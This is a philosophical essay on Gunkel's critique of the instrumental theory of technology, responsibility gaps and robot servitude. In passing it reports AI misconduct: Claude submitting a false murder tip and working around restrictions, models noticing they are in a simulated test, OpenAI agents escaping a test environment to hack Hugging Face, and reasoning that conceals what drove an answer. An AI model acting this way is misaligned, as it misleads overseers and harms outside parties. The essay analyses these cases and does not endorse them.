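# David Gunkel's critique of the instrumental theory of technology, applied to robots and AI

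## What the instrumental theory of technology says

The instrumental theory of technology is the view that every technology is a means to ends that humans set, so only humans are responsible for its use. It is more a common-sense view than a doctrine with a founder, and most people who hold it have never heard its name. David Gunkel, a philosopher of communication and technology, has spent much of his career arguing that the theory has limits and does not fit some robots and AI systems. He has written 19 books, according to Northern Illinois University's profile, *David J. Gunkel, Ph.D.*, and makes most of this argument in three of them and two articles. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he asks whether a machine could be responsible for anything and whether anyone could owe it anything. "Mind the Gap" (online 2017, in print 2020) is about responsibility, while "The Other Question" (online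 2017, in print 2018) and *Robot Rights* (2018) are about rights. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he asks whether a robot fits either of the two categories used in law and morality, person and thing. Other scholars of the subject cite him often. For *The History of AI Rights Research*, Jamie Harris (2022) searched the academic literature on the moral consideration of artificial entities and found Gunkel's name in 73 of the 256 publications he had not written.

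### Heidegger's definition, and where he takes it

Gunkel takes his statement of the theory from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger says that everyone knows two answers to the question of what technology is. One is that it is a means to an end, and the other is that it is a human activity. He treats the two as a single definition, which he calls the instrumental and anthropological definition, because setting ends and finding and using the means to them are human activities.

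Heidegger grants that the instrumental definition is correct, even "uncannily correct", and that it holds for the most advanced devices of his day. A radar station is more complex than a weather vane, and a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine dwarfs a sawmill in a Black Forest valley, but people built all of them to serve human purposes. The definition also shapes how people approach technology. If technology is a means, people will want to handle it properly and remain its master, and this wish becomes more urgent the more technology threatens to slip out of human control.

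Gunkel quotes and builds on the opening of Heidegger's essay, but Heidegger himself moves beyond it. He holds that a correct statement picks out something that really belongs to a thing but may still miss what the thing essentially is: "the merely correct is not yet the true". So he asks what a means is. A means brings something about, which makes it a kind of cause, so he turns to the four causes that philosophers have taught since Aristotle. His example is a silver chalice. The silver, the shape of a chalice, the sacrificial rite for which it exists and the silversmith are jointly responsible for its being there. As Heidegger reads the Greeks, these four bring something hidden into view, so making, and therefore technology, is a way of revealing. Modern technology is distinctive because it reveals everything as stock to keep on call. The power station makes the Rhine a supplier of water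 pressure, and the airliner on the runway is transport on standby. Heidegger calls this way of revealing, in which humans take part without controlling it, Enframing (*Ge-stell*). He then takes back much of what he had granted and declares the merely instrumental definition "in principle untenable".

David Plunkett (2024), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, reads Heidegger's objection as a worry about human beings: modern technology discloses the world in a way that keeps people from encountering their own essence and living in light of it. Gunkel's question is very different. Heidegger's objection applies to a dam as much as to a robot, and it does not help decide who should answer for a particular device that injures someone. Heidegger also rejects Hegel's definition of the machine as an "autonomous tool", which is the starting point for Gunkel's distinction between tools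 and machines. He objects in a parenthesis that a machine, seen as standing stock, is "completely unautonomous". Gunkel can therefore cite Heidegger for the description of the common view, but not for his own reasons for finding it too narrow.

### Neutral tools

Calling something a "tool" usually implies that it is neutral. Andrew Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), calls the instrumental theory the most widely accepted view of technology and describes its tools as "standing ready to serve the purposes of their users". He identifies four claims in this idea of neutrality. First, a device is indifferent to the ends people choose for it. Second, it is indifferent to politics, so a steam turbine runs as well under socialism as under capitalism. Third, it rests on causal knowledge that is true everywhere, so what works in one society should work in another. Fourth, it can be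 judged by the same standard, efficiency, in every setting. If these claims hold, religious or environmental values can limit technology from outside, at some loss of efficiency, but they cannot change what it is.

Feenberg describes this view in order to reject it. He writes that modern technology is "no more neutral than medieval cathedrals" because it embodies the values of a particular industrial civilization, especially those of its elites. One of his examples is fast food, which an instrumentalist sees as a nourishing meal with less trouble. Feenberg points out that this assumes eating is a matter of taking in calories and ignores what the family dinner did for the family.

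Giving up neutrality does not mean giving up human control, and a chart in a lecture that Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, gave to Japanese undergraduates makes this easy to see. He sorts theories by two questions: whether technology is neutral or carries values, and whether humans control its development or it follows laws of its own. Instrumentalists choose neutrality and control. Feenberg's everyday specimen is the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people kill people. Heidegger, as Feenberg classes him, chooses values and no control. Feenberg himself combines values with control: devices carry values, and people could decide to build different ones. (When he calls technology "autonomous" in this chart, he is talking about the course of invention as a whole. Gunkel is mostly interested in single devices that act without an operator, which is another matter.)

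### Four claims

Gunkel treats the theory as a whole, but it is easier to test in parts, so this section divides it.

1. Technology is a means to human ends.
2. It is neutral in value.
3. Humans alone are responsible for what comes of its use.
4. Humans owe it nothing.

A corkscrew satisfies all four claims. Its purpose comes entirely from people's wish to remove corks from bottles. It works equally well for a wedding party and for a man who is drinking himself to death. If someone stabs a guest with it, the police arrest the attacker, and if the handle snaps and cuts a hand, the complaint goes to the manufacturer. Throwing it away wrongs nobody, except perhaps an owner who lent it. The claims fit together so well in cases like this that they are easy to mistake for a single claim.

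The theory's second claim, that technology is neutral, can be false while the other three hold. Deborah Johnson, who also wrote one of the founding textbooks of computer ethics, gives an example in *Computer systems* (2006) in which a child steps on a landmine many years after a battle and dies. The mine was a means to a military end. Its designers and the soldiers who laid it did not intend to kill this child, but their intentions explain why it lay there and why it went off, and Johnson insists on taking them into account. Nobody would suggest that people owe the mine anything. Yet it is "far from neutral", because its makers set it to explode under any sufficient weight, whoever is stepping on it. Even a successful attack on neutrality therefore leaves most of the instrumental theory in place, and Gunkel's own case depends on the other three claims.

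### Agents, patients and the blaming of machines

The third and fourth claims concern what moral philosophers call moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. A moral patient is one that others can wrong and can therefore owe something to. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and many people would say the same of a dog, so deciding whether machines can be agents does not settle whether they can be patients. In *2020: The Year of Robot Rights*, Gunkel (2020) asks in everyday words when it would make sense to say that something is the robot's fault, and when a robot might be due some social standing or respect. An instrumentalist would answer "never" to both questions. In *The Rights of Machines*, Gunkel illustrates this answer with a remark by the writer J. Storrs Hall that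 we have never thought of ourselves as having "moral duties to our machines, or them to us".

Johnson argues for the first half of that answer in detail. She borrows five conditions for action from philosophers of action. The agent must have internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and what she calls an intending to act; there must be an outward bodily event; the internal state must cause the event; the event must have an effect; and the effect must fall on a patient, meaning a recipient that can be harmed or helped. She allows that computers meet the last four without much difficulty. For example, a signal from a computer can switch off a life-support machine. But she thinks computers lack the intending to act. Suppose that John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not. Johnson says the difference is that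 John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom, and that moral responsibility makes no sense without that kind of freedom. She concludes that computer systems "are not and can never be (autonomous, independent) moral agents".

Johnson argues that designers and users have the same part in the action even when a program learns and then behaves in ways nobody foresaw. A neural network may be unpredictable, she says, but we have no way of knowing whether its unpredictability is like human freedom in the respect that matters. She imagines a program that searches the Internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and improves its methods as it goes. Its designer and its user may not know exactly what it does, but she thinks this shows only that they are engaging in risky behaviour.

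Her claim that machines can never be agents seems to need more support than she gives it. If we cannot know whether a machine's freedom resembles ours, we have no good grounds for calling it an agent, but that doesn't mean no machine could be one. She also concedes that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. Her practical advice to keep looking at the designers and users still holds if we merely lack good grounds for calling machines agents.

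According to Gunkel, defenders of the theory see two errors in blaming a machine. The first is logical. A machine does only what people made it do, so treating it as the author of its behaviour misunderstands what kind of thing it is. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this view in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Alan Turing later called this Lady Lovelace's Objection and disputed it.

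The second error is moral, because blaming the machine lets people escape responsibility. Helen Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, called this "the computer as scapegoat". Her examples include a bank clerk explaining an error and a student with a late paper. The excuse sounds reasonable, and people who have found one explanation tend to stop looking for the human part in what went wrong. Scapegoating is one of four barriers to accountability on her list. The others are the many hands through which a system passes, the habit of dismissing bugs as unavoidable, and owners' freedom from liability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited the list for machine learning. Johnson warns more broadly that talk of independent machine agents encourages people to believe that technology develops by a logic of its own, which makes them less likely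 to demand better designs.

One of these charges can hold without the other. The logical charge depends on a fact about programs, and it gets harder to apply literally as more of a system's behaviour comes from training rather than from written instructions. The moral charge would keep much of its force even if Lovelace were wrong, because it depends on what happens to human accountability once people get into the habit of blaming devices. But it assumes that somebody behind the machine deserves the blame, which Gunkel doubts in some cases.

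### The limits Gunkel sets to his claim

In "Mind the Gap", Gunkel describes his analysis as "critical and not normative". He wants to diagnose the difficulties that recent inventions create for the instrumental theory and evaluate the possible responses, and he says he does not mean to condemn instrumentalism as such. Lawn mowers, corkscrews and telephones are still tools, and the theory still fits them. He also does not infer from the theory's difficulties that present-day learning systems are moral agents, which he says "would be going too far". He considers social robots, which engineers design as companions, neither agents nor patients at the moment, but he denies that they are mere tools.

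Gunkel sets out the options for whom to hold liable, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, but does not choose among them. He accepts this limitation because he thinks philosophy is better suited to improving questions than to giving final answers.

Gunkel has less to prove than his book titles might suggest, because the instrumental theory is a claim about every technology. A single class of devices that does not fit is enough to show that the theory has limits, and examples of ordinary tools, such as corkscrews, are no evidence against him. His opponents have to show that each supposed exception is a tool after all, and that some human can fairly answer for what it does. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes this position on robots in general.

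## Machines that act on their own, and who is responsible for them

Gunkel's first reply to people who call every robot a tool is that much technology has never been a tool. "Mind the Gap" distinguishes tools from machines. A worker uses a tool, as a carpenter uses a hammer, whereas a machine does the worker's job. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* that a machine in motion performs with its own tools the operations that the worker used to perform with similar ones. The instrumental theory treats every technology as a tool that somebody uses, so it does not cover machines that replace the worker.

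The distinction is older than Marx. Hegel, lecturing at Jena between 1805 and 1807, defined the machine as an autonomous tool, one that is self-sufficient and independent. The political theorist Langdon Winner took up the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and explained why it is odd to call technology autonomous. For Kant, an autonomous will gives itself its own law, while a heteronomous one follows a law from outside. Technology should clearly be heteronomous, since it is supposed to follow human will, and calling it autonomous denies this.

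### The car without a driver

Gunkel's example is the self-driving car, which takes people to the same places as any other car but has no human driver. On 4 February 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, told Google in a letter that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver, because Google's design gave passengers no way to drive. The agency considered it more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing ...". However, it was interpreting one definition in the federal vehicle rules and did not decide who pays when such a car hits a cyclist.

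One objection is that people still use the machine. The owner of a driverless taxi uses it to make money and the passenger uses it to get home, so it remains a means to human ends. Marx would have agreed, since the same chapter of *Capital* describes machinery as a means for producing surplus value. But a means need not be a tool. A chauffeur is also a means of getting home, and nobody holds the passenger responsible for the chauffeur's driving. The objection supports the claim that technology serves human ends more than it supports the claim that humans alone are responsible, because no human is driving when the taxi crashes.

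Heidegger is harder to cite in support of Gunkel's argument. Gunkel takes Hegel's definition from a parenthesis in Heidegger. He mentions that Heidegger dismisses the definition there, but not that Heidegger asserts the opposite, that the machine has no autonomy. I don't think this seriously weakens Gunkel's argument, because Heidegger is describing a machine's role in a system of supply, and a taxi can steer itself through traffic and still be transport on standby. If anything, Heidegger's remark supports the objection about the owner.

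The bigger difficulty is that Marx's definition also fits a power loom. Looms took over the work of weavers two centuries ago, and when one injured a child, people might argue about whether the mill owner or the overseer was to blame, but they did not blame the loom. Gunkel says that the usual way of assigning responsibility has worked with little difficulty for over 2,500 years, which includes the industrial revolution. So replacing a worker cannot by itself make responsibility hard to assign. Gunkel needs another difference between looms and the newer machines, and the one he gives is that the newer machines learn.

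### AlphaGo, Tay and the responsibility gap

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its engineers trained neural networks on games between human experts and on games the program played against itself, and combined the networks with a search through possible continuations. They did not write its moves, and Thore Graepel, one of the program's creators, said that they had "no idea what moves it will come up with". Gunkel asks who won the match. An instrumentalist should credit the engineers, but most news reports credited AlphaGo, and a ranking site listed it as the second-best player in the world.

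That same month Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that adapted its conversation to what users of Twitter and other networks wrote to it. Within a day it was posting bigoted messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company first blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Then a vice-president, Peter Lee, apologized and said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. In Gunkel's reading of the apology, Microsoft took responsibility for failing to foresee the messages, not for the messages themselves.

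He uses both cases to illustrate what the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004 called the responsibility gap. People usually hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible for the harm it does, or nobody if nobody was at fault. Matthias thinks learning machines upset this practice, because it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they have enough control over. A learning machine can change the rules it follows while it is running, so its maker and operator may both lack that control, and blaming them anyway would offend our sense of justice.

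The two examples support this argument less well than they seem to. AlphaGo's moves surprised the people who built it, but they were moves in a board game and hurt nobody, so the only question was who deserved credit. Tay did do harm, but anyone familiar with Twitter could have predicted that kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted the exact wording. Johnson's answer, that people who release unpredictable programs take a risk and can be held responsible for it, seems enough for Tay. A convincing example of a responsibility gap would need a serious harm of a kind that careful people could not have foreseen, and some reason not to call it an accident.

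### Can a machine answer for itself?

Gunkel does not conclude that AlphaGo or Tay is a moral agent. He follows the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who traces the word "responsibility" to the verb "to respond", and notes that neither system can respond. AlphaGo has "nothing to say in response" when someone asks about a move, so its programmers had to explain its moves.

This reason is now dated, because a language model of 2026 will answer questions about its own conduct at any length, though the answers may not be accurate. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and that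 of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Even a true statement by a model may not reveal why it acted. In a 2026 test, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, into a simulated copy of an incident in which an earlier model had taken harmful actions. The newer models took such actions much less often, though still at rates the company considers concerning, and each time they had first stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore cannot show whether they would have held back in a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from it.

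Explaining an action is also only part of answering for it. Ricoeur describes legal responsibility as an obligation to compensate for harm or submit to punishment. A chatbot has no money, and it is unclear what punishing one would mean. Language models therefore weaken the reason Gunkel gave in 2017 for not treating such systems as agents, but his conclusion still seems right to me.

### Three responses and one false tip

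Gunkel considers three responses to the responsibility gap: keep the instrumental theory, give machines a morality of their own, or share responsibility between people and machines. He discusses them in general terms, so a real case helps show what each would involve.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled out a form there saying it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7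 October. The case is easy in one respect, because Anthropic built the model, set the task and ran it, so there is no dispute between maker and user over who is responsible.

Someone who keeps the instrumental theory can quickly answer that Anthropic is responsible here. Gunkel calls this response "Instrumentalism 2.0" and takes Bryson as its main defender. The law already has ways to assign blame. A producer can be liable for a defective design, an operator for malpractice, and legislators and licensing bodies bear political responsibility for letting a product into use. The Philadelphia police responded similarly, saying that technology companies must take all the steps necessary to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

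Gunkel sees a cost in this. Developers who must answer for everything a learning system does may keep useful systems off the market to protect themselves, and he supposes that Microsoft would have thought twice about Tay. He admits that some people would welcome this, since makers of medicines and vehicles already have to test their products. In the Philadelphia case the caution looks cheap. If Anthropic had kept the exercise off live websites, it is hard to see that the public would have lost much. (Gunkel also worries that strict instrumentalism creates a new class of slaves, but that matters more for robots that people grow attached to than for a program filling in web forms.)

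Others would build morality into the machine. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen propose "functionally moral" systems, which could make ethical decisions with little or no understanding of what they are doing. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson think computers might follow an ethical theory better than most people, who are inconsistent and struggle with complicated cases. Neither proposal requires the machine to be conscious. Gunkel points out that corporations are legal persons without being conscious, so the law could treat a machine as a person too if that proved useful.

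Part of the drawback Gunkel sees is philosophical, because people would have to rethink who counts as a moral subject. He also doubts that following rules is enough. The computer scientist Terry Winograd compares rule-following to the work of a clerk who cares about applying the procedure, not about getting an appropriate result. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, compares robots that follow rules in this way to psychopaths, who can behave acceptably without caring about anyone.

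Anthropic's remedy after July belongs partly to this second approach. It described most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", and said it was changing the training to make misbehaviour less likely. Persistence looks rather like the vice of Winograd's clerk. But better training does not move responsibility from Anthropic to Claude. If a later model sends another false tip, the police will presumably complain to Anthropic again. Gunkel combines two separable proposals, making machines behave acceptably and holding them accountable when they don't. An instrumentalist can accept the first as good engineering.

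The last response spreads responsibility over a network. F. Allan Hanson's "extended agency theory" assigns moral agency jointly to the people and devices that act together, and Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ethics concerns associations of humans and technologies rather than either alone. This approach suits events with many causes. Gunkel cites a study of 100 shipping accidents, which found that they mostly came from complex coincidences that the people involved could rarely have foreseen. For the false tip, the network would include the staff who chose to use live websites, the method that selected this website, the model, the police form and whatever marked the tip as spam. This describes what happened better than "Anthropic did it" does, and it shows several places where someone could have prevented the tip.

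Treating responsibility as shared does not settle how much each part has to answer for, a complaint Gunkel also makes. Somebody still has to divide up the responsibility, and people can use the division to protect themselves. Low-level defendants at Nuremberg blamed their superiors. Senior American officials blamed a few soldiers for the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. After the financial crisis of 2008, so many parties had a share of the responsibility that nobody ended up responsible. If Anthropic could assign part of the blame for the tip to a random choice of web page, it would avoid responsibility in the same way.

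### Is there a gap at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether Matthias found a real problem. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology has created a gap in responsibility. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several sides. An action may reflect on somebody's character, somebody may owe an explanation for it, and somebody may deserve blame or a penalty. If one of these has no suitable target, the others may still have one. In Philadelphia, Anthropic owed the police an explanation whether or not any employee deserved blame.

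Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, also think technology is not the root of the problem. They trace the dispute to older disagreements about responsibility, especially about how much weight to give reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, there is a responsibility gap whenever people feel resentment but can find nobody who deserves it.

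Others accept the gap and look for ways to close it. In *Mind the Gap*, which shares its main title with Gunkel's paper, Goetze explains that the gap arises because designers are causally far from the outcome, large teams dilute each member's part, and nobody can fully predict what the system will do. Goetze's solution is "moral entanglement", a tie between makers and their systems that can oblige the makers to take responsibility even for harm that was not their fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a person could volunteer in advance to take the blame for a robot's acts. This would work in an organization with a willing and suitably senior volunteer, though it might still seem strange to punish someone who had no control over the robot.

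Some philosophers accept the gap but are not troubled by it. Peter Königs argues that such gaps need not be a problem, and Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) calls the AI responsibility gap "not new, inevitable, unproblematic" in the title of an article. Champagne (2025) replies in *'Responsibility' plus 'Gap' equals 'Problem'* that this position makes no sense, because to speak of a gap is already to say that something is missing that ought to be there.

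Champagne seems right about the word "gap", but this doesn't settle much, because Königs could drop the word and speak of harm for which nobody is to blame. When lightning kills a walker, nobody is responsible and no responsibility is missing. Anyone who defends the gap has to explain why harm from a learning machine is different, and the natural explanation is that people chose to build and release the machine. But if those people were careless, they are to blame for their carelessness, and if they took every reasonable care, the harm looks much more like an accident. I suspect this dilemma rules out many supposed gaps, but not all, because a thousand people can each take reasonable care and together produce something that none of them individually would have released.

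Even when nobody deserves blame for damage, a legislature can make the manufacturer liable without proof of fault or require it to carry insurance. Punishment is harder to assign this way, because most people think it unjust to punish someone who did nothing wrong.

### Electronic persons or liable companies

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots themselves responsible for damage they caused. The same resolution proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, according to *该不该给AI发身份证？* ("Should AI be issued an identity card?"; Wang, 2026), an essay on Gunkel's books for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In April 2018, 156 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics from 14 countries wrote to the Commission to oppose the new status,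 which never became law. They argued that a robot's legal status could not be modelled on that of a natural person. Critics mainly feared that manufacturers would use the status to shift responsibility onto their robots.

The fear was reasonable, because a robot can pay damages only out of money somebody has given it, so a maker could limit its own losses by giving the robot little. Insurance and a compensation fund would pay victims without creating a new kind of legal person.

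American officials took the opposite view in September 2026. On 15 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Six days later he said that an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). At the end of the month Vice-President JD Vance told AI companies that they were responsible for the products they developed, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said that AI models are ultimately products and that their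 makers should answer for them.

This is the instrumental theory as government policy. Bessent also gives what amounts to an answer to Matthias. In an interview described by Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, he said that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to". A company may not control what its agents do at a given moment, but it controls whether they run.

The law is less settled than these statements suggest. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts think existing product liability and cybersecurity laws may be too weak for the purpose. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, and a model's behaviour depends on both the company that made it and the customer who deploys it. The government's position has also changed. By November its AI task force was urging agencies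 to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

Wang also reports that, at the Senate hearing where Hawley spoke, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego observed that current law requires proof of intent, so a company might escape punishment if its AI carried out the act by itself. The company did not intend the act, and no court can convict the model. This is closer to Matthias's gap than the AlphaGo and Tay cases are. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Civil liability without intent is common, but criminal liability for something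 nobody at the company intended would need more justification, and Matthias's question about fairness still applies to it.

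## The robot as servant, from Čapek's play to the dispute over slavery

People who think that humans must answer for everything a robot does still have to decide what place robots should have in human life. The usual answer, that robots should be servants, is as old as the word "robot". The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word in *R.U.R.*, a play published in 1920 and first performed in January 1921. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, the firm that makes the robots in the play. Čapek had thought of calling his artificial workers *labori*, but his brother Josef, a painter, suggested *roboti*, from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces *robota* to a Slavic root meaning "slave".

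### Čapek's workers

Old Rossum creates Čapek's robots by chemical and biological means, not from metal, because he wants to prove that God is unnecessary. Young Rossum turns the discovery into an industry. One robot can do the work of two and a half men. Helena, who campaigns for the robots' freedom, befriends Radius, a robot the firm's Dr Gall has given an unusually large brain. Radius smashes statues, refuses to work and tells her, "I don't want any master. I want to be master over others." Helena saves him from the stamping mill, and he later leads the revolt that destroys mankind, which has already lost the ability to have children. Jordan reads the play as a critique of mechanization and its effects on people, so the robots stand partly for factory workers.

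In a review of Gunkel's book *Person, Thing, Robot*, Smith (2023) says that Gunkel notes early in the book how strongly science fiction shapes ideas of what machines are. The origin of the word "robot" is good evidence for this, because it shows that people expected artificial workers to serve them before anyone could build one.

The origin of the word "robot" is no evidence of what robots are or what anyone owes them. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations for a living, but nobody infers from this that a laptop is a person. Today's robots also have little in common with Čapek's. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, describes the characters in *R.U.R.* as "modified clones" and says that owning such beings would be unethical. The play is therefore not a counterexample to her view that robots should be servants, and if anything, she would object to the changes Dr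 Gall made to Radius's brain.

### Bryson's case for servants

Bryson came to the subject in the mid-1990s, when she was part of a team at MIT that was building a humanoid robot. At the time it did not work and was only a torso and a head with cameras for eyes. In Molinsky's *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of a podcast about science fiction, she recalls that passers-by told her it would be unethical to unplug the robot, and that she pointed out it wasn't plugged in. Her paper on the experience, "Just an Artifact", attracted little notice, so she later gave the argument a more provocative title.

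In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Bryson says she uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own". She defines a robot as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks. She makes four claims: servants are useful provided nobody is dehumanized; a robot can be a servant without being a person; it is right for people to own robots; and it would be wrong to let people think their robots are persons.

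Bryson bases the last claim on people's control over robots. People choose a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will acquire them, and no robot would exist if people had not decided to build it. She concludes that treating a robot as a peer is a mistake, and a harmful one, because people have limited time and attention for social life and what they give a robot they cannot give each other. She allows for exceptions, since isolated old people are healthier with a dog and some might benefit similarly from a robot.

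The other drawback concerns responsibility. Bryson sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun when nobody expects it from a dishwasher. She also describes an unstaffed railway station whose machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk at a small station could. But when a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologize and find the passengers a taxi to the airport.

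The railway example supports her argument less well than the gun example does. The passengers are stranded because the railway company saved money by not employing a member of staff, not because anyone mistakes the ticket machine for a person. They would still be stranded if everyone called the machine a servant.

Bryson also argues that robot builders have a duty to make robots to which owners have no obligations. Builders should continuously back up a robot's memory elsewhere and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. They should avoid a human shape where they can and give owners access to the robot's program. She sees no reason for builders to make a robot suffer when someone mistreats it, even if that were possible.

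Under the instrumental theory, humans owe nothing to any device, whereas Bryson requires builders to make only devices to which humans owe nothing. In a 2016 update to her post on clones, she argued briefly that people will own whatever they manufacture and that nobody should own a moral subject, so nobody should manufacture one. The conclusion follows, but it leaves open what to do if a company builds one anyway. On Bryson's premises, owning that robot would be wrong, and the advice to treat it as a servant would no longer apply.

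Bryson has since given up the word "slave". She had assumed everyone agrees that humans cannot be slaves, so calling robots slaves would make it obvious that they are not human. Many readers thought she meant that robots could be like humans and that people should treat them badly anyway. She now accepts that nobody can use the term without invoking its human history, and she no longer uses the line in talks.

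Bryson's opposition to legal personhood for robots has, if anything, hardened. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, calls her 2010 chapter early work and says it is impossible to build an artefact that is a human being's peer. She argues that if the law gave responsibility to something a company can manufacture and copy quickly, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". This is a stronger argument against electronic persons than any in the 2010 chapter, because it does not depend on what robots are like inside. But even if an artefact cannot be a human being's peer, people could still owe it something, as they do a dog.

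### Responses that people cannot help

Gunkel objects that to follow Bryson's rule, people would have to suppress reactions they cannot help. Bryson's own experience supports this objection. The colleagues who worried about unplugging the torso were well educated, and many of them must have known how little it could do. Bryson herself was uncomfortable watching a video of a Boston Dynamics engineer repeatedly poking a humanoid robot with a stick as it tried to lift boxes. Experimenters have also recorded signs of empathy in people who watch someone mistreat a robot.

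In Tenderium's September 2026 interview *When AI Answers Back*, Gunkel says that engineers often tell people to stop anthropomorphizing machines, and he replies, "We can't help ourselves." People attribute minds to pets and objects, and also to one another, because nobody can observe another person's consciousness directly. He regards the habit as a feature of social life and thinks the task is to manage it rather than stop it.

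Bryson asks for less self-control than this objection suggests. She says in her chapter that people will go on talking to their robots, as some talk to plants and doorknobs, and that nobody needs to stop them from naming or petting a robot. She wants most people to understand that it is a machine and to spend time and money on it accordingly. People can do both, just as someone can cry at a film without believing that the actor has died. Bryson and Gunkel both want to manage how people respond to robots, and they differ mainly over whether accurate information would be enough.

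However, Bryson's method of keeping robots from seeming human works less well now. A builder can leave off a robot's face, but an assistant that people use by talking to it will seem human in at least that respect. Bryson's definition of a robot covers such assistants.

### What servants may do to their masters

Gunkel calls proposals like Bryson's "slavery 2.0". The harm he has in mind falls on the owners and their society, so his objection does not require that robots feel anything. He cites the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who described American slavery in *Democracy in America* (1835). Tocqueville travelled down the Ohio River, between the slave state of Kentucky and the free state of Ohio. He thought white people in Kentucky despised work because slaves did it, and that the masters had become idle and fond of hunting and fighting, while people in Ohio respected work and prospered.

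Immanuel Kant made a related argument about animals. He thought that people have no direct duties to a dog, but that a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to serve him damages his own humanity, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people too. In Molinsky's podcast, Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, applies the same idea to robots: "If you treat a thing like a slave, you're going to develop certain symptoms."

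These arguments rely on different mechanisms, and neither transfers easily to machines. Tocqueville's depends on free people looking down on a task because slaves perform it, but dishwashers have not made washing dishes by hand shameful. Slave-owners also used force against people who suffered and resisted, and this probably shaped the owners more than having someone else do the work. Kant's depends on resemblance. If it applies to machines at all, it should apply more to a robot that cries out than to a robot vacuum cleaner, and more to cruelty than to giving orders, which is all most robot owners will do.

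An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Researchers would randomly assign some households an assistant that responds only to polite requests, and the others one that accepts any order. After some months, observers who did not know which assistant each household had would record how its members treated waiters, colleagues and each other. Random assignment matters because people who are rude to machines may be rude to everyone anyway.

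In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Alexis Hiniker and colleagues had an animated character teach 22 children to say "bungo" whenever its speech slowed down. Afterwards a parent and then a researcher spoke slowly to each child. Most of the children tried the word on the parent, but only a few tried it on the researcher. So a habit learned from a machine can carry over to people. But the experiment involved a harmless word and a short session, so it provides little evidence about adults who spend years with an assistant that never objects to anything.

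Machines might also make people behave better by giving them an outlet. Bryson mentions preliminary evidence that sexual assaults became less common as Internet access spread, though this correlation has many possible explanations. The risk Gunkel describes is plausible, but we cannot judge its size from Tocqueville and Kant.

### Comparing robots with enslaved people

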